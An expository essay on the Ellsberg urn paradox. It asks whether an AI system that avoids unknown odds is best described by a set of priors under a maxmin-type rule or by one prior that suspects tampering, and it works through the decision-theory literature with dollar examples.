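# Does an AI system that avoids an urn of unknown composition hold a set of priors, or one suspicious prior?

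## The urn experiment and the two readings of it

In the Ellsberg experiment, an agent can bet on a ball from an urn whose mix of colours it knows, or make the same bet on an urn whose mix it does not know. Many people choose the known urn, and an AI system may well do so too. Economists and philosophers still disagree about why. On one reading, the agent has a range of probabilities for the unknown mix rather than a single one, and it guards against the worst in the range. On the other, it has an ordinary probability distribution that makes the unknown urn a bad bet, perhaps because the agent suspects that somebody has stacked it.

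In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls each. The known urn holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls, which the subject can check. The subject has no information about the ratio of red to black balls in the unknown urn, which could hold anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. Ellsberg's prize was $100. This report uses $20, which keeps the figures small without changing the logic. A subject who bets on red gets $20 if the ball drawn is red and nothing if it is black.

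Ellsberg asked people four questions. The first two were whether they would rather bet on red or black when drawing from the unknown urn, and when drawing from the known urn. People typically did not care in either case. The other two were which urn they would rather draw from if red won, and which if black won. Most picked the known urn both times, a small minority picked the unknown urn both times, and some stayed indifferent throughout.

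He gathered these answers informally, "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and some came from leading theorists of the day. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the standard theory. Jacob Marschak broke with it cheerfully. Leonard Savage, whose axioms Ellsberg was challenging, was among those who broke with it and stood by their choices after thinking them over, at least when Ellsberg last tested him. Laboratory work since then has found the pattern often, though not everywhere. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, cite a survey of 39 experiments in which slightly more than half of the subjects, on average, avoided the unknown odds. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, expected to find the same, but the rule that best predicted choices in their experiment was to treat the unknown colours as equally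 likely.

### What a single probability allows

The standard theory treats a probability as a guide to betting. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, give the example of a man who thinks $25 is the fair price for a chance to win $100 if some event happens. He would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet at that price. His probability for the event is 0.25, even if he has never put a number on it. On the known urn, the fair price of a bet that pays $20 if red is drawn is $10.

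Expected utility extends this to any choice. The agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total. If utility is proportional to money, the bet on the known urn is worth 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $0 = $10. That $10 is the agent's certainty equivalent, the sure payment it finds as good as the bet. The assumption about money affects only the dollar figures, because with two possible outcomes, any expected-utility agent that prefers $20 to nothing chooses the urn with the better chance of winning.

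Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility using one probability distribution and one utility function. Pawitan and Lee point out that the agent need not be aware of either. So the theorem applies to a language model as readily as to a person. We only need the model's choices to fit a probability distribution, and don't have to find one stored inside it.

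A single distribution of this kind, which gives every event one number, is a sharp prior. An agent with a sharp prior can still be quite unsure what the unknown urn contains. If it gives each of the 101 possible mixes the same weight, its probability of red is the average share of red balls across the mixes, which is 0.5. If another agent is certain that all the balls are one colour and gives each colour even odds, its probability of red is also 0.5. Both agents value the bet at $10 and have no reason to prefer the known urn, because only the average share of red matters to them, not how spread out their guesses are.

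If the agent takes the known urn when red wins, any sharp prior with P(red) below 1/2 explains the choice. The agent might think, for example, that the unknown urn holds about 40 red balls. If it also takes the known urn when black wins, the same reasoning puts P(black) below 1/2. But every ball is red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to 1, which is impossible if both are below 1/2. No sharp prior over the urn's contents therefore fits both choices.

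The argument works only if the agent strictly prefers the known urn. An agent that assigns red a probability of exactly 0.5 is indifferent between the urns, and it could pick the known one each time out of habit or because the experimenter mentioned it first. Ellsberg reported that many people still preferred the known urn when only 49 of its 100 balls were the winning colour, which a tie-break cannot explain. Kuzmics and colleagues build the same margin into a single choice among three bets: one on a colour that makes up 49 of the 100 balls in the known urn, and one on each of the two colours in the unknown urn. Someone who chooses the known urn must assign each colour in the unknown urn a probability of at most 0.49, so the two probabilities sum to at most 0.98.

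Ellsberg's better-known example uses only one urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". With a sharp prior, the first preference implies that P(red) > P(black). The second implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first. The two choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. A yellow ball loses both bets in the first pair and wins both in the second, so by that principle yellow should not affect which bet the agent prefers.

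### A set of priors

One response is to replace the single probability with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that the agent has not ruled out. For instance, an agent might allow any probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have a precise prior.

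The agent then needs a rule for choosing when its priors disagree. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that a subject facing the unknown urn has too little information to form one prior, so considers a set of them and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. The maxmin rule is to take the bet whose lowest value is highest. With the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst case for a bet on red is a 0.4 chance of winning, worth $8. The worst case for a bet on black is also worth $8, but it comes from the other end of the interval, where red has probability 0.6 and black 0.4. The known urn is worth $10 for either color, so the agent chooses it both times. The probabilities in each distribution add up to 1, but the agent uses a different distribution for each bet.

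The rule also fits the three-colour urn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies it to a set containing every possible split of the 60 black and yellow balls. The lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so with a $20 prize the lowest expected winnings are about $6.67 and $0. For "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", the lowest chances are 2/3 and 1/3, which give about $13.33 and $6.67. The rule therefore favours red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", which are the usual choices.

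Binmore and colleagues distinguish two versions of the rule by how wide the set of priors is: an objective version, in which the agent admits every distribution the stated facts allow, and a subjective version, in which it leaves some out for reasons of its own. Nothing in the description of the unknown urn rules out 100 black balls, so on the objective version a bet on red is worth $0, and the agent would rather draw from a known urn with one red ball in it. Few people are that cautious. The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 is subjective, because what the agent knows about the urn doesn't rule out probabilities outside it.

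Ellsberg thought that looking only at the worst case discarded real judgement. Under his own rule, the agent takes a weighted average of the bet's value on its best estimate and its value in the worst case, giving the estimate more weight the more it trusts it. If the estimate is 0.5, the worst case is an urn with no winning balls, and the estimate gets a weight of 0.8, then the bet is worth 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $0 = $8. He said that people who choose this way are conservative, not pessimistic. They act as if the worst case were somewhat more likely than they think it is, but, in the words of Ellsberg's abstract, "without actually expecting the worst".

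### One suspicious prior

On the other reading, perhaps the agent does expect the worst, which Ellsberg denied, or at least gives it a real probability.

Ellsberg considered something close to this when he wrote that a subject can always ask how likely it is that the experimenter has rigged the urn, how the trick would work, and what other bets are coming. But he treated the answers as more evidence about the urn's contents, to be included in the estimate, and he noted that people still tended to be indifferent between red and black. This treatment is right for one sort of rigging. If the experimenter filled the urn with a single colour in advance, and the subject cannot guess which, the probability of red remains 0.5. If the subject can guess, it has a fixed pessimistic prior, a sharp prior on which one particular colour is rare. If that colour is red, the prior explains why the subject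 avoids betting on red from this urn, but the subject should then be keen to bet on black.

The suspicion stops cancelling out once the trick can depend on the bet. Someone might swap the balls after the subject names a colour, or only offer bets they expect the subject to lose. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued in 2009 that people apply a rule of thumb from ordinary life, that someone who offers you a bet probably has an advantage over you. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on imprecise probabilities, their view is that this scepticism can produce Ellsberg's choices in a model that uses only precise probabilities.

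An agent might see a 20% chance that someone will turn the draw against whatever it bets on, and otherwise think red and black equally likely. If it bets on red, its chance of winning is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the bet is worth $8. The same is true if it bets on black. This differs from the impossible case because the two 0.4 figures belong to different situations. When the agent bets on red, it gives red a probability of 0.4 and black 0.6, and when it bets on black it reverses them, so the probabilities add up to 1 each time. The earlier argument depends on the chance of a red ball being the same whatever the agent bets on, and an agent with bet-dependent suspicion does not believe that.

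A system with one suspicious prior must trust the known urn more than the unknown one. If it thought someone could interfere with both draws equally easily, it would value both urns at $8 and have no reason to prefer either.

### Three agents that turn down the same bet

Put side by side, the maxmin agent, the agent with a fixed pessimistic prior and the suspicious agent value a $20 bet as follows.

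| Agent | Red, unknown urn | Black, unknown urn | Either colour, known urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin agent: probability of red anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | $8 | $8 | $10 |
| Fixed-prior agent: P(red) = 0.4 | $8 | $12 | $10 |
| Suspicious agent: 20% chance that someone turns the draw against its bet, otherwise 50/50 | $8 | $8 | $10 |

An observer who offers only the bet on red cannot tell which of the three agents is choosing. All three take the known urn and have the same matching probability, 0.4, which is the known chance of winning that they would find exactly as good as the bet. If the observer also offers the bet on black, the fixed-prior agent can be identified because it now chooses the unknown urn. The other two still assign the same dollar values to the bets, and they would do so with other numbers too.

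When an AI system avoids the unknown urn, its choices on the two colours fit a set of priors and a suspicious sharp prior equally well, even if those choices are perfectly consistent. Both readings also assume that the system has settled beliefs about the urn, which is open to doubt. The method of analysis can also decide between the two readings before any data come in. In *From Insurance to Urns*, Helzner (2026) gave urn gambles to GPT-4o and Claude, and stated that the study did not test for ambiguity aversion, the preference for known over unknown probabilities that no sharp prior over the contents explains. The statistical model he fitted to the choices assigned a single probability to every outcome, including those with unknown odds, so it could not have distinguished a dislike of unknown odds from a low estimate of them.

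The two readings predict different valuations when the setting changes. Suppose a sealed machine fills the unknown urn and draws the ball, nobody can touch the machine or the urn after the agent names its colour, and the agent believes all this. The suspicious agent should then become less suspicious. If its suspicion falls from 20% to 5%, its chance of winning rises to 0.475 and the bet is worth $9.50. With no suspicion left, the bet is worth $10 and the known urn has no advantage. The maxmin agent has learned nothing about the mix of colours, so its interval is still 0.4 to 0.6 and it still values the bet at $8.

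The difference between the two readings could also matter outside urn experiments. Imagine an AI system choosing between a repair method that works half the time and a new one with no track record, where the engineers can say only that the new one might be better or worse. No one is going to make the new method fail because the system picked it, so an agent whose caution came only from suspicion of other people would treat the two methods as about equal and would try the new one to save a little money. The maxmin agent would still rate the new method lower, as it would any option with unknown probabilities. Ellsberg saw that his own rule, which also gives weight to the worst case, steers the agent away from innovations with ambiguous results and towards familiar courses of action, sometimes even when their known risks are high. In a negotiation with a better-informed opponent, the suspicious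 agent may well be the more cautious of the two, with good reason. A developer who found the suspicious agent too timid could give it evidence that nobody can tamper with the outcome, but the maxmin agent would need data on how often the new method works.

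## The case for a set of priors

Ellsberg thought that the people who avoided his unknown urn were responding sensibly to having little information. When people choose between bets, they consider how much they want the prizes and how likely they are to win them. He argued that they also consider how good their information about those likelihoods is. He called a situation ambiguous when that information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. Someone can consider every hint about the unknown urn, arrive at even odds, and still feel that the estimate is based on almost no information.

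Ellsberg gave the example of an American who has never heard of cricket. If a coin toss decides which side bats first, the American can bet on it as calmly as anyone. Ellsberg would not have been surprised if the American behaved quite differently when he had to bet heavily on England to win the match. The American's best guess might be 50/50 in both cases, but he has evidence only for the coin's odds.

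A defender of Savage's axioms will object that the estimate already includes the worst case, so giving it extra weight counts it twice. Ellsberg imagined a subject replying that the extra weight favours options whose value doesn't depend much on which of the plausible probabilities is right, and that it gives up little if the best guess turns out to be good. He chose this way himself, and saw no obvious reason why people who do so should fare worse in the long run. He also reported that people who had seen a small sample from the unknown urn, such as two red and two black balls, were a little less reluctant to bet on it, though they would still pay much less than for a bet on the known urn. We would expect this if people are cautious because they have little information, although a sample might also reassure somebody who feared a trick.

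### The maxmin formula

Gilboa and Schmeidler, who published their model in 1989, gave the caution a precise form in the maxmin rule. The value of a bet f is

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where C is the credal set, P is one of the distributions in it, u is the utility function, and E_P[u(f)] is the expected utility of the bet if P is right.

They derived the formula from conditions on choices, much as Savage had derived expected utility. Under one condition, uncertainty aversion, an agent that finds two bets equally good likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Take an agent that values a $20 bet on red from the unknown urn at $8, and the same bet on black at $8. Half a stake on each colour pays $10 whichever ball is drawn, so the agent values this hedge at $10. An expected-utility agent that was indifferent between red and black would value all three at $10 and gain nothing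 from the hedge. Under another condition, certainty-independence, mixing two bets with the same sure payment, in the same proportions, never reverses the agent's preference between them. A sure payment cannot hedge either bet, so it gives the agent no reason to change its preference.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that the formula describes an agent's choices exactly when the agent meets these conditions and some more ordinary ones, such as transitivity. They also proved that only one closed and convex credal set fits those choices, unless the agent is indifferent between all options.

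If an AI system follows the maxmin rule, its matching probabilities for two colours determine its set of priors. Suppose its matching probabilities for red and black are both 0.40. These are the lowest probabilities of red and black in its set. Because the probabilities of the two colours must add up to 1, the highest probability of red is 0.60, and the credal set is the interval from 0.40 to 0.60. In general, if the matching probabilities are m(red) and m(black), the interval runs from m(red) to 1 − m(black), and its width is 1 − m(red) − m(black). For an agent with a sharp prior over the contents of the urn, the width is zero.

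### Why 0.40 does not settle the range

All this assumes that the agent follows the maxmin rule, which two matching probabilities cannot show. Even if it does, the set in the 1989 model represents the agent's preferences and need not match any set of probabilities in its thinking, as Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) point out in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. Nehring (2016) makes the same point about representation theorems in general. Such a theorem redescribes a pattern of behaviour in convenient mathematics, and we cannot formally infer the beliefs behind the behaviour from the behaviour alone.

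An agent whose answers give an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 might be sure that the chance of red lies in that range and be as cautious as possible within it, or it might think that almost any mix is possible and be only mildly cautious. The alpha-maxmin rule allows for both. Under this rule, a bet's value is a weighted average of its worst and best cases, with weight α on the worst and 1 − α on the best. (Some papers put α on the best case instead.) If the agent's set runs from 0.2 to 0.8, a $20 bet on red is worth $4 at worst and $16 at best, so with α = 2/3 its value is 2/3 × $4 + 1/3 × $16 = $8. A bet on black has the same value. If the agent rules out nothing and its set runs from 0 to 1, α = 0.6 also gives 0.6 × $0 + 0.4 × $20 = $8. The maxmin rule is the case α = 1, and it yields the narrowest set that fits the answers.

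Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed an agent that doesn't single out the extremes. It has a probability for each prior it considers relevant, and it values a bet by

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_P[u(f)])]

Here μ is a second-order distribution, which gives the agent's probability that each prior P is the right one. The function φ transforms expected utilities as a utility function transforms amounts of money. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens as expected utility rises, the agent dislikes a spread of expected utilities, as a risk-averse person dislikes a spread of prizes.

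Suppose the agent thinks the unknown urn contains either 20 or 80 red balls, with even odds. A bet on red is worth $4 in one case and $16 in the other, which averages $10. If φ is the natural logarithm, however, the agent finds the bet as good as a sure √($4 × $16) = $8. A bet on black has the same two values in the opposite order, so it is also worth $8. A bet on the known urn is worth $10 in both cases. This agent gives matching probabilities of 0.40 for both colours, yet it has one sharp distribution over the possible urns, under which red and black are equally likely. It values the unknown urn less because it dislikes not knowing which urn it faces, not because it is pessimistic.

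In an April 2003 working version of their paper, Klibanoff and colleagues criticised the maxmin model for not separating belief from taste. If one agent has a larger credal set than another, it may have less information, a stronger dislike of ambiguity, or both. Their model represents the information with μ and the dislike with φ. Epstein disputed this in 2010, and *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply to him, argues that his thought experiments pose no difficulty for the model. As the dislike of ambiguity grows without bound, the smooth agent's choices approach those of a maxmin agent with the same priors. An agent that considered only urns with 40 or 60 red balls would value the bet at about $9.80 if φ were the logarithm, and at $8 only in that limit. So on any of these three models, an agent with matching probabilities of 0.40 takes seriously a range of chances at least as wide as 0.4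 to 0.6, and how much wider depends on the model.

Other bets can distinguish between the models. Klibanoff and colleagues describe two options and four priors. Under the four priors, the first option has expected utilities of 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4, and the second has 1.6, 1.6, 3.4 and 3.4. The options have the same worst and best cases, so maxmin and alpha-maxmin agents are indifferent between them. A smooth agent that gives the priors equal weight prefers the first because its values are less spread out.

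The size of the stake can also help show whether an agent holds a set of priors. With utility proportional to money, the maxmin agent takes 20% off the unknown urn at any stake, so it values a bet with a $2 prize at $0.80, against $1 on the known urn. Nau (2001), in *Uncertainty Aversion With Second-Order Probabilities and Utilities*, describes an agent that treats red and black as equally likely but is averse to risk only when it bets on the unknown urn. Its discount grows roughly with the square of the stake. If it takes $2 off a bet with a $20 prize, it takes only about 2 cents off a bet with a $2 prize, so at the smaller stake it hardly cares which urn it gets. The subject in Ellsberg's imagined dialogue sounds more like this agent, since he would back his best guess "if we were betting with pennies".

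Much richer data on people also leave the width of the set open. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets. One paid off with a known probability of 1/3, and the other two with unknown probabilities that added up to 2/3. Holding equal amounts of those two removed the ambiguity. An alpha-maxmin model explained the choices of about 43% of the subjects better than a model with a single uniform prior, and the single-prior model did better for about 45%. The best-fitting α was typically just above 1/2, and at 1/2 the alpha-maxmin model becomes expected utility, so aversion was mild on average. The fitted formula can come from either the maxmin rule or alpha-maxmin, so a subject with a narrow range of priors and full caution can look the same as one with a wide range and little caution. The smooth model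 has a similar problem, because its ambiguity parameter and the scale of utility enter only as a product.

### Agents that cannot rank the urns

The agents described so far all prefer the known urn. Isaac Levi and Truman Bewley also thought that an agent can have several priors, but on their accounts it may have no preference between the urns. In *The Paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg*, Levi (1986) drew on the pragmatists Peirce and Dewey for the idea that an inquirer should suspend judgement on disputed points until inquiry resolves them. Until then, judgements of expected utility may not rank the options. As Helzner explains, Levi's account of the usual Ellsberg choices keeps the sure-thing principle but gives up the axiom that an agent must rank every pair of options. Someone who takes the known urn may have picked one of two options that they could not compare.

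Under Bewley's unanimity rule, as Gilboa and colleagues present it, the agent ranks one bet at least as high as another only if the first is worth at least as much under every prior in its set. Suppose the chance of winning a bet on the unknown urn ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 across the set. That bet is then worth between $8 and $12, depending on the prior, while a bet on the known urn is worth $10. Because the priors disagree about which bet is worth more, the agent has no ranking between them.

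Incomplete preferences differ from indifference in how they respond to a small bonus. If an agent is exactly indifferent, an extra cent on either option decides the choice. If its preferences are incomplete, even $1 may not. Adding $1 to the unknown urn raises its range of values from $8–$12 to $9–$13, which still includes the known urn's $10. Adding the $1 to the known urn instead makes it worth $11, which is still between $8 and $12. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong about agents that do not mind being shut down, uses the same test. An agent has a gap in its preferences if, after one option improves, it is still willing to pick any of the options it was willing to pick before.

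| Agent | No bonus | $1 for taking the unknown urn | $1 for taking the known urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp 50/50 prior | Either | Unknown | Known |
| Maxmin, 0.4 to 0.6 | Known | Known | Known |
| Incomplete preferences, 0.4 to 0.6 | Either | Either | Either |

A maxmin agent also turns down the unknown urn when it comes with a $1 bonus, so an observer can learn little from one refusal about whether an agent is maxmin or has incomplete preferences. The maxmin agent is indifferent when the bonus is $2 and takes the unknown urn when it is any larger. An agent with incomplete preferences has no such switching point, and may choose either urn until the bonus on one of them exceeds $2.

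Incomplete preferences alone cannot explain why a system takes the known urn almost every time, because they leave it free to take the unknown urn just as often. The system also needs a rule such as the one Gilboa and colleagues call Caution: unless every prior supports the uncertain option, the agent treats the option with known odds as at least as good. They show that if an agent starts with Bewley's preferences, keeps every ranking on which its priors agree, and uses Caution to complete the rest, it ends up with the maxmin rule and the same set of priors, provided it also meets the usual consistency conditions. They regard Caution as a demanding assumption, but it gives the maxmin rule a more appealing rationale than a belief that the worst will happen, because the agent only needs a good reason before it gives up known odds.

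### The argument from symmetry

The best argument that an agent which avoids the unknown urn has more than one prior is that it has no reason to distrust either colour. Ellsberg's questions fixed the winning colour. Suppose instead that the agent may choose it. If the agent has a sharp prior over the contents of the urn, it can choose the colour it thinks more likely, which must have a probability of at least 0.5. The agent with P(red) = 0.4, for example, chooses black and values the bet at $12. So an agent with a sharp prior can never strictly prefer the known urn. If it is indifferent between the colours, its prior is 50/50, and it should be indifferent between the urns. Pessimism about one colour therefore cannot explain why an agent that is indifferent between the colours would still pay to avoid the unknown urn.

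In *A Variation on Ellsberg*, Eliaz and Ortoleva (2011) gave subjects this freedom. Of the 60 chips in their bag, 20 were black and the other 40 were red or green in an unknown split. In a single question, Caltech students could bet on black, red or green to win $20. Black has a probability of 1/3, and any sharp prior gives red or green at least that much, so nobody with such a prior can strictly prefer black. Of the 80 subjects whose answers across the questionnaire were transitive, 67 chose black.

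Eliaz and Ortoleva concede that they could not separate strict preference from indifference. Nor could they let subjects tick several options and have one picked at random, because someone who dislikes ambiguity might tick several just to get the random choice. But if all 80 subjects had been indifferent and had picked at random, only about 27 would have chosen black. The order of the options probably doesn't explain the result either, since black came first for about half of the subjects and last for the others. Subjects may still have shared a habit of choosing the known colour when indifferent. The version from Kuzmics and colleagues, with 49 winning balls in the known urn, would rule that out.

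The experiment also limits which credal sets can explain the subjects' choices. Another bet paid one dollar for each chip of the subject's colour in the bag if that colour was drawn, so both the chance of winning and the prize were unknown. Among the subjects who chose black over the ordinary bet on red or green, 74% ranked this double bet at least as high as the ordinary one, and 40% ranked it above black. Suppose a maxmin agent's worst prior for red assigns probability 1 to there being exactly 15 red chips. The double bet is then worth $3.75, the ordinary bet $5, and the bet on black $6.67, so the agent would rank the double bet last, unlike most of these subjects. If the worst prior instead gives a 3/8 chance of 40 red chips and otherwise none, the average is still 15 and the ordinary bet is still worth $5, but the double bet is worth $10. The maxmin rule can therefore account for these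 subjects only if even their pessimistic priors give some probability to there being many chips of the winning colour. Eliaz and Ortoleva call this "skeptical pessimism".

The most serious objection to the argument from symmetry is that it rules out only pessimism about a particular colour. An agent with bet-dependent suspicion expects poor odds on whichever colour it bets on. It can therefore be indifferent between red and black and still avoid the urn, even when it can choose the colour.

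Suspicion can also account for the double bet. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the bag contains no chips of the colour it names, and otherwise considers every split from 0 to 40 equally likely. It values the ordinary bet at $5.33, black at $6.67 and the double bet at $7.20. This ranking was the most common in the experiment. The procedure counts somewhat against suspicion, because one draw settled everyone's bets, so a trick against someone who had named red would have helped someone who had named green, though subjects may not have thought of that.

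Ellsberg's rule gives the colours weights that change with the bet. He noted that such weights would also suit a true pessimist. The pessimist and the conservative subjects Ellsberg had in mind make the same choices and differ only in what they expect to happen.

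## The case for a single suspicious prior

An agent might expect to lose on the unknown urn because it thinks one particular colour is rare, because it thinks whoever filled the urn knew which bet was coming and chose the mix to make it lose, or because it thinks somebody will interfere with the draw after it has bet. The first belief cannot explain why an agent avoids betting on either colour. The other two make the odds depend on the bet, so either can explain the choice with a single probability distribution.

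An agent that anticipates exploitation can learn about the urn from the bet it is offered. A comment on *the savage theorem and the ellsberg paradox*, a LessWrong post, explains this for the three-colour urn. If you know that an experimenter wants to exploit you, and he asks you to choose between red and one of the uncertain colours, you should expect fewer balls of the uncertain colour than you did before. If he asks about the pairs of colours instead, you should expect more. For the same reason, people hesitate to bet either way with somebody who may know more than they do.

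Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the experimenter has picked a colour at random, left it out of the unknown urn, and will now offer a bet on it. Otherwise, it expects the urn to hold an even mix on average and the offer to be honest, with either colour equally likely. Before any offer arrives, its probability of red is 0.5. An offer on red leaves the chance of cheating at 20%, but if the experimenter is cheating there are no red balls, so the probability of red falls to 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An offer on black raises the probability of red to 0.6, which leaves black at 0.4. The agent therefore values either bet at $8, using one distribution over urns and offers throughout.

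The cheat in this story has to choose one mix. An agent that considers both offers on the same urn cannot think that both colours are scarce, because its two probabilities must again add up to 1. So anticipation explains Ellsberg's choices only when the offers reach the agent separately. Researchers often test language models this way, asking each question in a fresh conversation, so the model never learns that anyone offered the other colour. Tampering can explain the choices even when the agent considers both offers together, because someone who can swap the ball after hearing the bet can defeat either colour.

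### The urn as a game

The idea of an opponent behind the urn goes back at least to 1968, when Hans Schneeweiss suggested that Ellsberg's task could be a zero-sum game, in which the other player loses whatever the subject wins. He also calculated the most cautious way to play it, according to Dominiak and Duersch's *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games* (2015). Their own version uses an urn with 10 red balls and 20 that are black or yellow. One player chooses the split between black and yellow, and the other makes both of Ellsberg's choices, red against black and "red or yellow" against "black or yellow". The second player wins $1 for each bet that comes up, with a separate draw for each. A bettor who chooses red and then "black or yellow" knows the odds of both bets and expects to win $1 in total, whatever the split. A bettor who chooses red and then "red or yellow" expects between $0.67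 and $1.33, depending on the split, and a hostile opponent can keep that to $0.67 by including no yellow balls.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Here the hostile filler puts in 10 black and 10 yellow balls, and the bettor takes the known odds. But all the bettor's strategies do equally well against an even split, so it has no reason to pay for the known odds. Known odds protect a bettor from an opponent who guesses its plans, but in equilibrium the opponent gains nothing by guessing. An agent that values the unknown urn at $8 rather than $10 must think the opponent may have stacked the urn against the bet the agent is about to make.

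### Healthy scepticism

In *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation* (1992), the statistician Joseph Kadane defended expected utility as a guide to how people should choose. Much of the psychological evidence against the theory did not trouble him, since it shows only that people depart from it. The examples of Ellsberg and the French economist Maurice Allais are a more serious challenge, because departing from the theory seems reasonable in them. Kadane replied that expected utility is calculated from the decision maker's own beliefs, whatever the experimenter has announced. He argued that neither example is a paradox if those beliefs include some chance that the person making the offers is acting strategically.

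Allais's example shows how much a little suspicion can affect choices. In its usual form, many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and v, the first preference requires 1 > 0.1v + 0.89, so v < 1.1, while the second requires 0.1v > 0.11, so v > 1.1.

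Suppose that v is 1.2 and the agent sees a 2% chance that someone will force the worst outcome of whatever it picks. The sure million has only one outcome, so its value stays at 1. The value of the alternative gamble falls from 1.01 to about 0.99, so the agent takes the million. The other two gambles each lose 2% of their value, so the agent still prefers the 10% chance of $5 million.

Every probability in Allais's example is stated, so this suspicion extends to known odds. To make Ellsberg's choices, the agent still has to distrust the unknown urn more than the known one. It might reasonably do so, because someone can rig the unknown urn without lying, whereas cheating on the known urn means breaking a promise that the agent can check.

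In *SSB and Weighted Linear Utility As Expected Utility with Suspicion* (1991), published a year before Kadane's paper, Bordley and Hazen described an agent that treats the prizes attached to events as evidence about how likely the events are. Suppose the agent multiplies a colour's odds by 2/3 when $20 is attached to it. Even odds on red become 2 to 3, a probability of 0.4, and the bet is worth $8. If the $20 is on black instead, the odds of black fall in the same way. Bordley and Hazen showed that under reasonable circumstances such an agent behaves as though it followed one of two rival theories that economists had developed for people who break Savage's axioms. One of these, skew-symmetric bilinear utility, allows circular preferences.

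### An extra state in the three-colour urn

In *A theory of robust experiments for choice under uncertainty*, Grant, Kline and colleagues (2016) worked out how little suspicion is needed to explain the choices in Ellsberg's three-colour example. Ellsberg's argument assumes that the subject considers three states of the world, one for each colour, and that the colour drawn does not depend on the bet. Grant and colleagues add a fourth state, s\*, in which the ball is not red and the experimenter swaps black for yellow, or yellow for black, whenever that makes the subject lose. Bets on red, on black and on "red or yellow" all pay nothing in s\*. A bet on "black or yellow" still pays, because it wins on either colour.

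They give red, black, yellow and s\* the probabilities 1/3, (1 − e)/3, (1 − e)/3 and 2e/3. Two thirds of the balls are black or yellow, so e is the chance that the experimenter interferes when a black or yellow ball is drawn. With a $20 prize, the four bets are worth the following:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Value if e = 0.2 | Value if e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $6.67 | $6.67 |
| Black | (1 − e)/3 | $5.33 | $6.60 |
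| Red or yellow | (2 − e)/3 | $12.00 | $13.27 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $13.33 | $13.33 |

A bet on red beats a bet on black by e/3, and "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow" by the same amount. Any e above zero therefore produces Ellsberg's pattern while the agent still obeys Savage's axioms. The sure-thing principle lets an observer ignore yellow balls, but not s\*, because in s\* "black or yellow" pays and "red or yellow" does not.

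A tiny doubt is enough because the agent starts out indifferent. With e = 0, it thinks the three colours are equally likely and has no preference within either pair, so even the slightest doubt breaks both ties in the same direction. Grant and colleagues prove a general version of this. Roughly, an experiment gives convincing evidence against a theory only if the observed ranking can't be produced by breaking ties in a ranking the theory allows. Ellsberg's original questions don't meet this standard.

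If the agent leans towards one colour, a tiny doubt is not enough to make it avoid betting on that colour. Suppose it expects 36 black balls and 24 yellow, so that black has a probability of 0.4 before any suspicion. It will prefer red to black only if (1 − e) × 0.4 is less than 1/3, which requires e to be above 1/6, or about 17%.

The size of the discount indicates how strong the suspicion would have to be. An agent with a 1% suspicion chooses red over black but values red only about 7 cents more. The two-urn agent, which pays $10 for the known urn and $8 for the unknown one, would have to put the chance of sabotage at 20%. Grant and colleagues suggest also eliciting a certainty equivalent for each bet, which can rule out a tiny suspicion as the explanation but not a 20% one.

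### Why sabotage and caution give the same prices

A 20% suspicion produces exactly the prices of a maxmin agent, and the match is no accident of the numbers. Start with an ordinary distribution P, and let the agent fear that P may be wrong. Its credal set contains every mixture (1 − e)P + eQ, where Q can be any distribution at all. Statisticians call this a contaminated prior. The maxmin rule looks for the Q that does a bet the most harm, which is the one that puts all its weight on the bet's worst outcome. So the value of a bet f is

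V(f) = (1 − e) E_P[u(f)] + e min u(f)

where min u(f) is the utility of that worst outcome.

An expected-utility agent with a single distribution can follow the same formula. Suppose it believes that with probability 1 − e the draw is honest and P is right, and that with probability e a saboteur will bring about the worst outcome of whatever bet it has made. Its expected utility is then (1 − e) times the expected utility under P, plus e times the utility of the worst outcome.

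With an even P and e = 0.2, the contaminated set is the maxmin agent's interval from 0.4 to 0.6, and by the formula both agents value a bet on either colour at $8. Both value the hedge that puts half the stake on each colour at $10, because it pays the same whichever colour a saboteur forces. The formulas agree for every bet that pays according to the colour of the ball, so an observer couldn't tell the agents apart by offering such bets, however many and whatever the prizes.

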